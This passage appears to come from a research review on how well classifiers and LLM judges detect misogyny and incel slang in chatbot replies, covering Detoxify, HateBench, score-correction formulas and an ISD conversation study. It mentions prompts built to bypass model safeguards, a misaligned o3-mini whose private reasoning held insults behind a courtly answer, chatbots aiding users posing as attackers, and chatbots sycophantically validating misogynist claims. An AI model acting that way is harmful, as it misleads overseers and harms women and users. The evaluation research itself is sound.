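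The clearest gains were in detecting extremism. One task was to rate how urgently an English text needed intervention. Training on incel posts raised the F1 score from 64.6% to 68.1%, even though the test texts were mostly jihadist or far-right. For rating how radical a text was, the largest gain was 5.2 points. In French, results improved in some versions and worsened in others, which isn't surprising because the forum posts were mostly English.

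The gain for misogynist hate speech was much smaller. Training on incel posts raised the F1 from 78.8% to 79.9%, and de Kock and colleagues don't report whether the difference is statistically significant. Training on Stormfront posts made no difference to the misogyny score but raised the score for hate against immigrants from 77.0% to 78.1%. It makes sense that each forum would help with the kind of hate it specialises in, but changes of about one point could easily be noise.

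Gajo and colleagues found almost no gain for misogyny with Incel BERT either, even though their test posts came from the incel forum itself, where further training should have helped most. Both teams also trained their models on labelled examples of hate, and the models may have learned most of what the task required from those examples. Domain adaptation might help more without labelled examples, but neither study tested that.

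### Models released since 2024

Most of the models in these tests date from 2023 or 2024, and current models are far more capable. The closest recent study is *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), which tested models' definitions of queer slang in 1,024 English sentences. The models still did worse than people, but they improved when the prompt specified the kind of slang and included the whole sentence. In a sample checked by hand, no definitions were completely wrong once the sentence was included, though some still missed cultural nuances.

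*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini found the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek had the best balance between finding coded reviews and avoiding false alarms. A researcher who switched from one of these two models to the other would probably get a different count from the same reviews.

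The strongest current models very likely interpret established incel words more accurately than Llama 3.3 did, since "mogging" is now a dictionary's word of the year and Wiktionary has a category for incel slang. New words will remain a problem, because a model can't learn a word from training that ended before the word appeared.

The weaknesses of smaller models still matter because researchers don't always use the strongest ones. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, considered only small open models for labelling slang on Reddit because they had roughly 100 million comments to process. Anyone scoring chatbot replies on that scale would face the same constraint.

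### What to add to a judge's prompt

A researcher can give a judge a glossary, example posts, retrieved background texts or a written policy. In retrieval, a program searches a collection for passages related to the text and adds them to the prompt. Crescenzi and colleagues tried retrieval with Wikipedia, slang entries from Wiktionary and two books on misogyny, one of them Manne's *Down Girl*. The table lists the additions with measured effects.

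| Addition | Task and measure | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions that name the forum | Recognising incel words (F1) | +10.0 |
| Forum's name and ten example posts | Defining incel words (share correct) | +45.6 |
| Slang definitions | Detecting misogyny in Italian (recall) | +2.5 |
| Slang definitions | Detecting misogyny in English (recall) | −16.0 |
| Passages from books on misogyny | Detecting misogyny in Italian (recall) | +3.2 |
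| Passages from books on misogyny | Detecting misogyny in English (recall) | −24.3 |
| Policy that permits reclaimed slurs | Recognising reclaimed slurs (F1) | +19 |

The evidence is strongest for giving models example posts, but only to help them explain words. The posts led to more false alarms when models had to recognise slang. A sensible compromise might be to have a model draft a definition from ten posts, let a specialist correct it, and give the judge only the finished definition. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

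A glossary in a prompt should probably be short. Wang and colleagues gave small models 1,333 Reddit comments from 23 communities that have their own slang. When the prompt contained one term and its definition, the best model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, had an F1 of 93.4% at deciding whether the comment used the term in its slang sense. With the community's whole glossary in the prompt, its F1 fell to 84.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 86.6% to 63.2%.

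That drop is partly because the model also had to find the terms. A program can find them by simple word matching and give the model only the relevant entries, which is how Wang and colleagues labelled their full dataset. But every prompt in their test included definitions, so the test can't show how much a definition helps.

Crescenzi and colleagues compared prompts with and without definitions, but their English results are hard to interpret because the published prompts also differ in other ways. The English prompt without retrieval contains three examples, all labelled misogynist, which may make the model more likely to label a message misogynist, while the slang prompt has only one. The search found book passages for only 40.8% of the English messages, yet recall fell by 24.3 points. If the passages alone caused the drop, they must have changed the label of about six in ten of the messages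 that received a passage. It seems more likely that the wording of the prompts caused some of it.

Retrieval helped the model explain some posts. In a post about makeup, the model first took "roasties" for something women wear, but a dictionary entry corrected this. Another post mocked a "roastie" for thinking that women can be "fa", short for "forever alone". The joke relies on the incel belief that any woman can find a partner whenever she likes. With the dictionary entry, the model identified "roastie" as an insult but misread the post as a comment on promiscuity.

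Two of the researchers compared the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. In English, they preferred an explanation based on retrieval in 86 cases and the plain one in 27, but up to three retrieval-based explanations competed with each plain one. Allowing for that, they chose the slang-based explanation 50% of the time it was available, the book-based one 54% of the time and the plain one 46% of the time. The gap between the book-based and plain explanations was larger in Italian, at 41% to 22%.

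The program also selected the offensive sense when Wiktionary listed several. That suits a collection in which every message is misogynist, but it could lead a judge to misread harmless text as offensive. Glossary entries for words like "toilets" or "rope" should therefore include the innocent meaning too.

The evidence that a written policy helps is weaker. Full instructions helped models recognise incel words, but applying a definition of misogyny to a text is a different task. The policy on reclaimed slurs that Chance and Chang tested with ShieldGemma also lowered the scores for real insults. A judge's prompt still needs a definition of misogyny so that readers know what the score means, but no study here shows that the definition helps the judge understand incel slang.

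## Experiments on classifiers scoring generated text

Only one study seems to have tested a general toxicity classifier on incel-style text written by a language model. In *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation*, Snoswell, Nelson and colleagues (2023) trained one model on a very misogynist forum and another on a milder one, then checked whether the classifier could tell the two models' output apart. They concluded that it couldn't in any meaningful way, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

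### Two models trained on Reddit forums

The team started with Pythia 12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters that continues whatever text it receives. They fine-tuned two copies, training one further on posts from r/Incels and the other on posts from r/ForeverAlone, a forum for lonely people. In their view, the two forums differ mainly in how misogynist they are, so a good measure of misogyny should give the r/Incels model the worse score.

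The rest of the method resembles *RealToxicityPrompts*. For every prompt, the two fine-tuned models and the original each generated 25 completions of 20 tokens, and Detoxify scored them. The researchers summarised the scores in two ways.

The first is the expected maximum toxicity. For each prompt, it takes the highest score among the 25 completions, and then it averages these maxima over all N prompts:

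(1/N) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ,₁, …, sᵢ,₂₅)

Here sᵢ,ⱼ is the score of completion j for prompt i. The second measure is the share of completions that Detoxify flagged as toxic. For comparison, the researchers counted how often completions matched a lexicon of misogynist terms.

| Measure | Original model | r/ForeverAlone model | r/Incels model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity (0 to 100) | 49.35 | 76.71 | 35.05 |
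| Share flagged (%) | 6.65 | 9.08 | 12.03 |
| Rate of lexicon matches | 5.72 | 5.50 | 9.40 |

The share flagged ranks the r/Incels model as the most toxic of the three, as it should, but the expected maximum ranks it as the least toxic, which is absurd. Training on r/Incels multiplied the share flagged by 1.8 and the lexicon rate by 1.6, so by this comparison the classifier was more sensitive to the change than the lexicon.

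Comparing the two fine-tuned models with each other gives more support to the researchers' claim. The r/Incels model uses lexicon terms at 1.7 times the rate of the r/ForeverAlone model, but the classifier flags only 1.3 times as large a share of its output. The lexicon separates the two forums better, though it is too strong to say that the classifier can't separate them at all.

Detoxify also flagged the r/ForeverAlone model more often than the original, while the lexicon rate hardly changed. This may be because lonely people insult themselves, and a model trained on their posts would produce sentences like the despairing example from earlier, which is toxic but not misogynist. Nobody labelled the completions by hand, so this is a guess.

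### Why the two toxicity measures disagree

One model can have more flagged completions than another but a lower expected maximum if its flagged completions are concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose two models each write 25 completions for each of ten prompts. Flagged completions score 0.9, and the highest score on any other prompt is 0.1.

| | Flagged completions | Prompts they fall on | Share flagged | Expected maximum |
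|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 30 of 250 | 3 | 12% | 34 |
| **Model B** | 23 of 250 | 8 | 9.2% | 74 |

Model A generates more toxic text, but seven of its ten prompts produce none. Model B generates less of it, but most of its prompts produce at least one toxic completion. These invented results are close to the real ones for the r/Incels and r/ForeverAlone models.

If the published figures are right and the threshold was 0.5, the usual choice, the r/Incels model's flagged completions must have been concentrated in some of the prompts. If 12.03% of completions had been flagged at random, about 96% of prompts would have had at least one. The expected maximum would then have been at least 48, because every flagged completion scores 50 or more on this scale. The published figure was 35.05, so at most 70% of prompts had a flagged completion, and probably far fewer. By similar reasoning,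 at least 53% of prompts had one for the r/ForeverAlone model.

Perhaps the r/Incels model became abusive mainly when a prompt touched on women or dating. If so, the expected maximum would be a poor measure of misogyny, because it barely rises when a model is abusive ten times on the same subject instead of once.

The reversal could also come from a mistake in the table. The paper's appendix prints 32.05 where the main table has 35.05, so at least one number is wrong. The r/Incels model has the lowest expected maximum with either number, but if the r/Incels and r/ForeverAlone results were also swapped by mistake, correcting them would remove the reversal.

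The experiment has other limits:

- Without human labels, it can't give a miss rate or a false positive rate. It relies on the assumption that a model trained on a more misogynist forum writes more misogyny. That is a reasonable assumption about averages, but it says nothing about any single completion.
- Detoxify stood in for Perspective because the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of that size leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set unexplained by the other, and the two could differ more on incel slang than on ordinary comments.
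- Twenty tokens are enough for a slur but rarely for an argument. The completions therefore probably contain little of the politely worded doctrine that general classifiers seem most likely to miss.

### What the lexicon counts

The case against Detoxify depends partly on whether the lexicon from *Exploring Misogyny across the Manosphere in Reddit* (Farrell, Fernandez and colleagues, 2019) is a better measure of misogyny. If the lexicon mostly picks up incel dialect, a model trained on r/Incels would score higher just for reproducing that dialect.

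Farrell and colleagues took their words from existing lists rather than from the forums. They combined lists of harassment terms, violent verbs, hate speech and swearwords, and added 57 incel coinages that another researcher had catalogued. One member of the team went through the resulting 2,454 terms and kept 1,300, sorted into nine categories.

The largest category is racism, with 670 terms. Homophobia has another 126, so about 61% of the "misogyny" lexicon concerns race or sexuality. Farrell and colleagues explain that they included these two categories to capture hateful speech in general, but a misogyny score based on the whole list also counts racist and homophobic terms.

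The most frequent matches are also rather ordinary words. Across seven Reddit communities, the top term for belittling women was "female", with about 121,500 occurrences, compared with about 9,100 for "roastie". The top term for physical violence was "hit". The top term for racism was "black", and the second was "bigger", which seems to be a mistake. The sentence "a bigger car hit the black one" would match the lexicon three times.

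Incel dialect is concentrated in a category called stoicism, which is meant to cover enduring a life without intimacy. Its most frequent words are "incel", "chad", "cuck", "cope" and "blackpill". The next table uses the published category scores to show what changes when this category is removed. The first two columns come from Farrell and colleagues, and the third is calculated by subtraction. The overall scores are exact sums of the nine category scores, so they may count some posts more than once.

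| Community | All matches (% of posts) | Stoicism words | Without stoicism |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/IncelsWithoutHate | 29.8 | 9.7 | 20.0 |
| r/IncelTears | 27.9 | 7.2 | 20.8 |
| r/Braincels | 27.7 | 8.8 | 18.9 |
| r/MGTOW | 23.2 | 1.4 | 21.7 |

Dialect accounts for nearly a third of the lexicon matches on r/Braincels, then the main incel forum on Reddit, but only 6% of those on r/MGTOW. r/Braincels scores higher than r/MGTOW when the stoicism words are counted and lower when they are left out. So at least some of the increase in the lexicon rate after training on r/Incels could come from words like "chad" and "cope", which a model would pick up whether or not it became more misogynistic.

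A more serious problem is that the lexicon can't distinguish misogynists from people quoting them. Members of r/IncelTears collect incel posts in order to condemn them, yet their forum scores slightly higher than r/Braincels, whether or not the dialect words are counted. The highest overall score belongs to r/IncelsWithoutHate, which Farrell and colleagues included as something of a control because it was supposed to be less hateful. They found that its members also discussed hateful posts from elsewhere and that outsiders seemed to have infiltrated and harassed the group, which could plausibly explain the score.

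Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used the same lexicon alongside Perspective in *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*. Both gave high scores to incels and Men Going Their Own Way, but their scores for the Red Pill community differed. Perspective rated it about as toxic as Men Going Their Own Way, while the lexicon put it level with the much milder men's rights activists. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which was right.

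The lexicon therefore can't be used as the standard for showing that Detoxify fails. Snoswell and colleagues show that the lexicon and Detoxify, both imperfect, give different results on the same generated text, and that one of Detoxify's summary measures can give a nonsensical ranking.

### No replication so far

Snoswell and colleagues called their results preliminary, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. ADM+S, the Australian research centre behind the work, describes the project as completed and lists only the 2023 paper on its project page, *The Toxicity Scalpel*.

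In *Measuring misogyny*, two of the researchers, Nelson and Suzor (2024), later examined over two million tweets about the defamation trial between Johnny Depp and Amber Heard. They found that users criticised Heard both for crying too much and for smiling, and both for having too little evidence of abuse and for having recorded it. These contradictory criticisms rarely appeared in the same post or even the same thread. Nelson and Suzor argue that labelling posts one at a time misses this kind of misogyny, and that researchers need to measure it in aggregate.

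Their data are tweets, but the argument would apply to chatbots too. Each of a chatbot's replies could be defensible on its own, while together they consistently treat women with more suspicion than men who describe the same abuse. A classifier that scores one reply at a time would not detect this, however well it recognized incel slang.

### Hateful text from chatbots

Other researchers have compared classifiers with human labels on generated text, though the text didn't focus on incel slang. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, including women. Half the prompts asked for negative text and half for positive or neutral text. The researchers also repeated the prompts with instructions designed to bypass the models' safeguards, since most of the models would otherwise have refused to write much hate.

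Two specialists labelled each of the 11,016 texts as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and a third decided when they disagreed. Agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846). After removing the refusals, the researchers tested eight classifiers on the remaining 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts.

In *HateBench*, Perspective did fairly well on generated text, with an F1 of 0.821, compared with 0.679 on human-written social media comments. The other seven classifiers also did better on the generated text. Machine writing therefore isn't always harder to classify than human writing, though Gehman and colleagues had seen hints that it was with GPT-2. The *HateBench* prompts named the target group, which probably made the hate unusually explicit.

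Performance varied widely with the model that wrote the text. The table compares Perspective's results on text from two OpenAI models. Its last row is estimated from the published F1 scores, accuracies and label counts.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective's F1 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| Harmless texts that contained profanity | 17% | 53% |
| Harmless texts that Perspective flagged | 18.5% | 53.7% |
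| All texts that people labelled hateful | 72% | 31% |
| All texts that Perspective flagged (estimate) | 72% | 67% |

For GPT-3.5, Perspective's mistakes roughly cancelled out, and it would have given almost exactly the right total. For GPT-4, it would have reported more than twice the true share of hateful texts. A researcher relying on Perspective would have concluded that the two models were about equally hateful, when the human labels show a large difference. (These shares don't describe ordinary use, because so many of the prompts tried to provoke hate.)

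Shen and colleagues blame the classifiers' errors on GPT-4's habit of swearing for emphasis. In one case, OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged a GPT-4 text about women that the human labellers considered harmless. They also suggest that GPT-4's more varied and less natural wording confused the classifiers. If so, it apparently didn't make Perspective miss much hate, since Perspective caught an estimated 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts. Nearly all its errors on GPT-4's texts were therefore false positives.

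Most people would expect the opposite error with incel slang, though both errors could come from relying on familiar words.

Shen and colleagues looked for such words directly by replacing one word at a time with a placeholder and measuring how much the score changed. For Perspective, the most influential words included "gay", "inferior", "burden" and "weak". "Women" isn't among the top 15 words for any of the three classifiers they report, although several other group names are. This fits the earlier evidence that the word adds little to a toxicity score.

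### Newer models and an automated judge

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models. They reproduced most of the original classifier results. On the original texts, Perspective had an F1 of 0.819 and OpenAI's newer moderation endpoint had an F1 of 0.838.

The models had changed. GPT-3.5 produced less than half as much hate as before, and GPT-4 produced none. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, also produced none and refused over 80% of the time. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts out of 1,836.

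If a model writes no hateful text in a test, every text that a classifier flags is a false positive. The model's toxicity score then measures only how often the classifier is wrong. A misogyny score for a well-guarded chatbot could easily have this problem, at least when the prompts are as simple as these.

Becker and colleagues couldn't label 16,524 texts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini as an LLM judge. They first tested it on the original human-labelled texts. Its labels matched the human ones 86.4% of the time and it found 91.8% of the hateful texts, which was about as good as the best classifiers. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and missed 299 hateful ones, so it would have counted 4,090 hateful texts instead of 3,641, or 12% too many.

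The judge's accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. In a new hand-labelled sample of 100 texts per model, it made no mistakes on GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS but disagreed with people on 36% of the texts by OPT, an older Meta model that often writes incoherently. People in the original study also had trouble with such texts, and their agreement was only 0.610 for OPT and 0.714 for Dolly2. Snoswell and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Pythia family, on which Dolly2 is built, so human labels for those models' completions might have been less reliable than usual.

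OpenAI's endpoint outperformed the other classifiers on the new texts. Becker and colleagues suspect that this is partly because another OpenAI model supplied the labels, and the two may make the same mistakes.

Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each classifier its best F1 on the labelled texts, but nearly all the classifiers then wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in this category and wrongly flagged 508 others. That is more than the generated dataset contains for any one group, so the count presumably includes human-written comments. The problem disappeared when they went back to the original study's results, so they blame their own thresholds, which evidently worked badly for this group despite being the best overall.

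### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would take text from models that use incel slang, as in the study by Snoswell and colleagues, and have people label every text, as in *HateBench*. It would also have to separate slang from misogyny. The r/Incels model probably produced more of both than the r/ForeverAlone model, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which of the two an instrument had detected.

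The simplest solution is to collect four kinds of text, illustrated here with invented sentences:

| | Incel slang | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| **Misogynist** | "Foids only respect men who frighten them." | "Women only respect men who frighten them." |
| **Not misogynist** | "My brother is gymcelling to looksmaxx for his wedding." | "My brother is working out to look good for his wedding." |

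The sentences in each row mean the same thing. If a classifier flags only the one on the right, the slang caused the miss. If it misses both, slang isn't the main problem, and training the classifier on new words won't help much. In the bottom row, a classifier that flags only the slang version is reacting to dialect.

Fine-tuned models could write the texts with slang, and people who know the slang could translate them into ordinary English. The experiment should also include replies in which a chatbot quotes or explains incel slang, because ordinary chatbots would probably use these words mostly in that way. The texts should be as long as real chatbot replies.

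The labels matter most. Yoder and colleagues note that a well-known Reddit dataset labeled by trained annotators leaves out r/Incels and r/Braincels, so a team couldn't simply reuse its labels. Several people who know the slang should label each text without knowing which model wrote it or how any classifier scored it, and they would need an option for incoherent text.

These experiments would also need a written definition of misogyny. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) offers guidelines based on decades of psychological research on sexism, and compares how well three language models apply them and an older set. Labeling the same texts with two sets of guidelines would show how much a classifier's error rate depends on the definition.

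About 385 texts of each kind would be enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. That makes 1,540 texts in total, which a small team could manage. Each language version of a sentence should count as one text, and each prompt should supply only one original, because 25 completions of the same prompt provide much less information than 25 completions of different prompts.

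The team could then run Detoxify, a moderation endpoint, a guard model and an LLM judge on all the texts. They should set the thresholds on a separate sample beforehand. The judge should come from a different company than the models it scores, and the team should run it with and without a glossary. Having the judge reason in steps might help. Crescenzi and colleagues do this by prompting the model to state a text's implied assumption before deciding whether the text is misogynist.

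Even this wouldn't show whether a classifier ranks real chatbots correctly, since the four kinds of text would appear in artificial proportions. The team would also need a random sample of replies from several chatbots to realistic questions, again labelled by humans. If the classifier and the labellers rank the chatbots in the same order, the errors may not matter much for comparisons. If the orders differ, the error rates from the first part would help explain why, and the team could use them to correct the scores.

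The questions in this second part should come in matched pairs, one about a man and one about a woman, such as two otherwise identical accounts of abuse by a partner. Labellers could then compare the replies and look for the double standards that Nelson and Suzor describe.

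## How classifier errors change a chatbot's misogyny score

A chatbot's misogyny score is usually the share of its replies that a classifier flags. If researchers know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can calculate how far the score is from the true share of misogynistic replies, and when the mistakes would cause two chatbots to be ranked in the wrong order.

### The observed rate

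The flagged replies include the misogyny that the classifier caught and the harmless replies that it flagged by mistake. Suppose a share p of all replies is misogynist. The classifier catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, so the total share it flags is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Epidemiologists have long used this relationship for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

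In a hypothetical example, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies scores two chatbots. Model A's misogynistic replies are in plain English, and model B's are mostly in coded words.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misogynist replies (p) | 4% | 8% |
| Share of those that the classifier catches (s) | 80% | 25% |
| Correctly flagged (s·p) | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Wrongly flagged (f·(1 − p)) | 1.0% | 0.9% |
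| **Observed score (q)** | **4.2%** | **2.9%** |

Model B produces twice as much misogyny as model A but gets the lower score. The detection rates are invented, but they are close to Perspective's for the explicit hate in Civil Comments and the implicit hate in ToxiGen.

Model B would get the higher score only if its true rate of misogynist replies were more than (0.80 − 0.01)/(0.25 − 0.01), or about 3.3, times model A's. Even if 13% of its replies were misogynist, it would still score slightly lower than model A.

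The same classifier will have different catch rates on two chatbots if one uses coded words in a larger share of its misogynist replies. If the classifier catches 80% of misogyny in plain English and 10% in coded words, a catch rate of 25% for model B means that nearly four in five of its misogynist replies use coded words.

### When the score is too high

Missed misogyny lowers a score and false positives raise it. The two cancel out when

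p = f/(f + 1 − s)

For model A this happens at 4.8%, a little above its true rate, so its score is slightly too high. For model B it happens at 1.3%, far below its true rate, so its score is much too low.

False positives matter most when misogyny is rare, as it probably is in the ordinary replies of a well-guarded chatbot. If one reply in 1,000 is misogynist, and the classifier catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies, the score will be about 1.1%, and 93% of the flagged replies will be harmless. When real cases are this rare, even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than true cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancies documented in police crash reports, warns of the same problem.

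A chatbot can also get a bad score for explaining misogyny. A hypothetical model C never writes anything misogynist, but many of its users ask what incel words mean, and one in ten of its replies explains slang. The classifier flags 40% of those explanations and 1% of the other replies, so model C scores 4.9%, the worst of the three.

A good explanation of why a post is misogynistic often has to repeat the insult. The guidelines that Crescenzi and colleagues gave their human evaluators include a post in which a man calls his wife a "sandwich making machine". The sample answer that gets full marks quotes the phrase and says that it reduces women to domestic labour. LLM judges can also misjudge such cases. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025), language models labelled some anti-sexist posts as sexist, including one that accused politicians of resorting to misogynist slurs.

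### Correcting the score

A team that knows s and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. It gives the correct rate for both models: (0.0416 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01) = 4% for model A, and (0.0292 − 0.01)/(0.25 − 0.01) = 8% for model B.

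But if the team measures the catch rate only on model A and uses it for both chatbots, model B's corrected rate is 0.0192/0.79, or 2.4%, which is further from the true 8% than the uncorrected 2.9%. With f = 1% and model A's catch rate, model C's corrected rate is still 4.9%, although its true rate is zero.

Lee and colleagues show that a team can reuse a judge's error rates when the share of positive cases changes, but this holds only if the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. Coded words break that condition because they give equally misogynist replies different chances of being caught.

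Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that shared error rates can fail badly in practice. Two LLM judges marked biology answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind. Correcting the marks with shared error rates widened this gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other.

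Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but made the margins of error too wide to be useful. The best method in the test, PPI++, starts from human-labelled answers and gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points. The test scored biology answers, but scoring misogyny raises the same statistical problem.

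The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The classifier scored n replies, and people labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ misogynist replies to measure the classifier's errors. Suppose n is 10,000, m₀ is 500 and m₁ is 100 for each chatbot. The 95% interval is then 2.8% to 5.2% for model A and 3.4% to 12.6% for model B. These intervals overlap even though model B gives misogynist replies twice as often. Scoring more replies would barely narrow them, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled replies.

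The variance grows quickly as s approaches f, and no correction is possible when the two are equal. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a similar case, in which an LLM judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in automated transactions. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. If it reports none, the true rate could be anything.

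### Which chatbots would be affected

The reversal between models A and B requires a chatbot that writes misogyny in coded words. How likely that is depends on what the chatbot is doing:

| Situation | Likely use of slang | Most likely error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant replies | Quoted or explained | Too high for explanations, too low for polite agreement |
| Role-play | Depends on the character | Either |
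| Replies to users who write in slang | Sometimes copied from the user | Too low |
| Models trained further on forum posts | Frequent | Too low for coded misogyny, possibly too high for harmless slang |

These are expectations. Recent evaluations cover parts of the table, but they rarely combine coded replies with a general classifier.

#### Ordinary assistant replies

Several tests avoid classifiers by asking the model for a number or a yes-or-no answer. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), models rate harm to a woman and to a man on a numerical scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave abuse an average rating of 1.48 when the victim was a woman and 7.00 when the victim was a man, but rated torture at 7.00 for both.

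*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a questionnaire designed for people, to measure how far models' answers agree with plain statements such as "Women are too easily offended." *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often models' answers agree with sexist statements in German or disagree with anti-sexist ones. The scores were low overall and highest for uncensored models and the Occiglot models.

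Coded words can't distort these results, because no classifier interprets the model's prose. But a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves in conversation. The study of psychometric tests also gave models questionnaires about moral values, and scores on four of the scales had negative or only weak positive correlations with the models' behaviour.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examined conversations instead. The study, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tested ten chatbots on misogyny, antisemitism and hatred of migrants. Two analysts held separate conversations of up to ten turns with each chatbot. Both then coded all 1,800 replies by response type and by risk on a scale from 1 to 5.

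No automated classifier was used, so the results don't depend on one recognising slang. The published opening prompts on misogyny contain no slang. A typical one asks why women "get all the breaks and favours in society these days". The analysts also improvised follow-up questions, which ISD did not publish, so slang may have come up later.

The nine mainstream chatbots challenged the user's views in 49% of their replies on misogyny and actively encouraged them in 1.7%. Twenty-one replies, about 4%, had a risk score of 4 or 5. The tenth chatbot, Arya, from the far-right platform Gab, actively encouraged the user in 58% of its replies on misogyny. The versions tested, such as ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest.

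#### Role-play

Three of the chatbots in the ISD study were companions, which simulate a friend or partner. Their average risk on misogyny was 1.9, slightly above the 1.7 of the mainstream general-purpose chatbots. The analysts had configured the companions to be "edgy" and "unafraid to speak the truth", among other traits, which may partly explain the difference.

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving models an unpleasant character, such as "a nasty person", significantly raised the toxicity of their output. A nasty character probably uses familiar insults, which a general classifier can catch, but one written as an incel would be more likely to use slang.

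#### Replies to users who write in slang

In *AI Sycophancy and the Manosphere*, a small student project at the University of Washington, Dietmeier, Tanzeen and Miller told Llama 3.3 that it was a fellow incel on Reddit and had it reply to real posts. Its approving replies often contained "blackpill", "chad", "foid" and "incel".

The study first scored the replies with VADER, a tool that rates how positive or negative a text sounds, but VADER recognised almost none of the study's manosphere terms as negative. A list of accepting and rejecting phrases also worked poorly. The final method used a language model that was given both the post and the reply. It classified Llama as agreeing with 47 of 50 posts that contained manosphere terms.

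VADER measures sentiment, not toxicity, but its failure is the closest this evidence comes to directly showing a general tool misreading incel slang in chatbot replies. The 47 agreements are harder to interpret because the instruction to act as a fellow incel invited agreement, and agreeing with a post about loneliness isn't misogyny. Counting "foid" in the replies also doesn't show how many were hostile.

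Another test included incel terms in some of its prompts but measured whether chatbots would help with an attack. According to ASIS, an association for security professionals, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users interested in committing violence, and eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped in more than half of their responses. A chatbot could refuse to help and still agree with everything the user said about women, so these results can't be used as a misogyny score.

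#### Models built for the subculture

Models trained on forum posts, such as the one that Snoswell and colleagues trained on r/Incels, are the likeliest to behave like model B.

Similar chatbots exist outside the laboratory. In her newsletter *Citation Needed*, Molly White describes a custom chatbot that rates men's looks in incel slang. It calls one man "Chadlite-tier" and recommends limb-lengthening surgery for "heightmog hell". When asked about women, it gives factual-sounding answers that echo the pseudoscience of incel forums. A general classifier could therefore make both kinds of mistake on the same chatbot, flagging the unfamiliar slang about men's looks and missing the calmly worded claims about women.

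### Polite agreement

A chatbot can endorse incel doctrine without using any slang, and teaching a classifier new slang won't help it detect those answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without the usual safety training, which was asked what it really thought about women and men. Its private reasoning included crude insults as options, but its answer was almost courtly, describing a cosmic order in which "women support and entice, and men lead and protect".

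Agreement with a misogynistic message can be even harder to detect. If a user writes that women only respect men who frighten them, the chatbot might reply, "That makes sense, and I'm sorry you had to learn it the hard way." The reply doesn't mention women, so the classifier must also be given the user's message to have anything to flag.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of excessive agreeableness in language models, found that chatbots use soft and emotionally validating phrases more often than people do. These phrases are usually harmless, but they make agreement with a hateful claim sound kind.

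In the ISD study, 19.5% of the mainstream chatbots' replies on misogyny accepted the user's framing without challenge, over ten times the share that actively encouraged it. This suggests that unchallenged acceptance could matter more than open hostility. A classifier that caught only active encouragement would miss most of the replies the analysts found troubling. However, nobody ran a classifier on these replies, and accepting a user's framing doesn't always amount to misogyny under the working definition.

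Across all three topics, the analysts found 40 replies that mainly challenged the user and offered resources but also validated part of the harmful claim. A single score can't represent both the challenge and the validation in such a reply.

Agreement also tends to increase over a conversation. The average risk score for replies on misogyny rose by 0.5 between the first and tenth turns. For Nomi, one of the companions, the average across all topics rose by 1.5, and in one conversation its replies had become misogynist by the tenth turn. Scoring only the first reply would miss these increases.

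The formula shows that a classifier cannot measure polite agreement with misogyny if it flags such agreement at the same rate as harmless replies. If it flags 1% of each, a chatbot that politely agrees with misogynists in 20% of its replies will score 1%, and so will one that never does. No correction to the score can separate the two, so the team needs human labels or a tool that can detect agreement.

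### One tool as filter and judge

Perspective's errors could spread widely because so many researchers used it. Of the 241 papers in the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, 18 criticised the tool itself, and the others used it in four ways:

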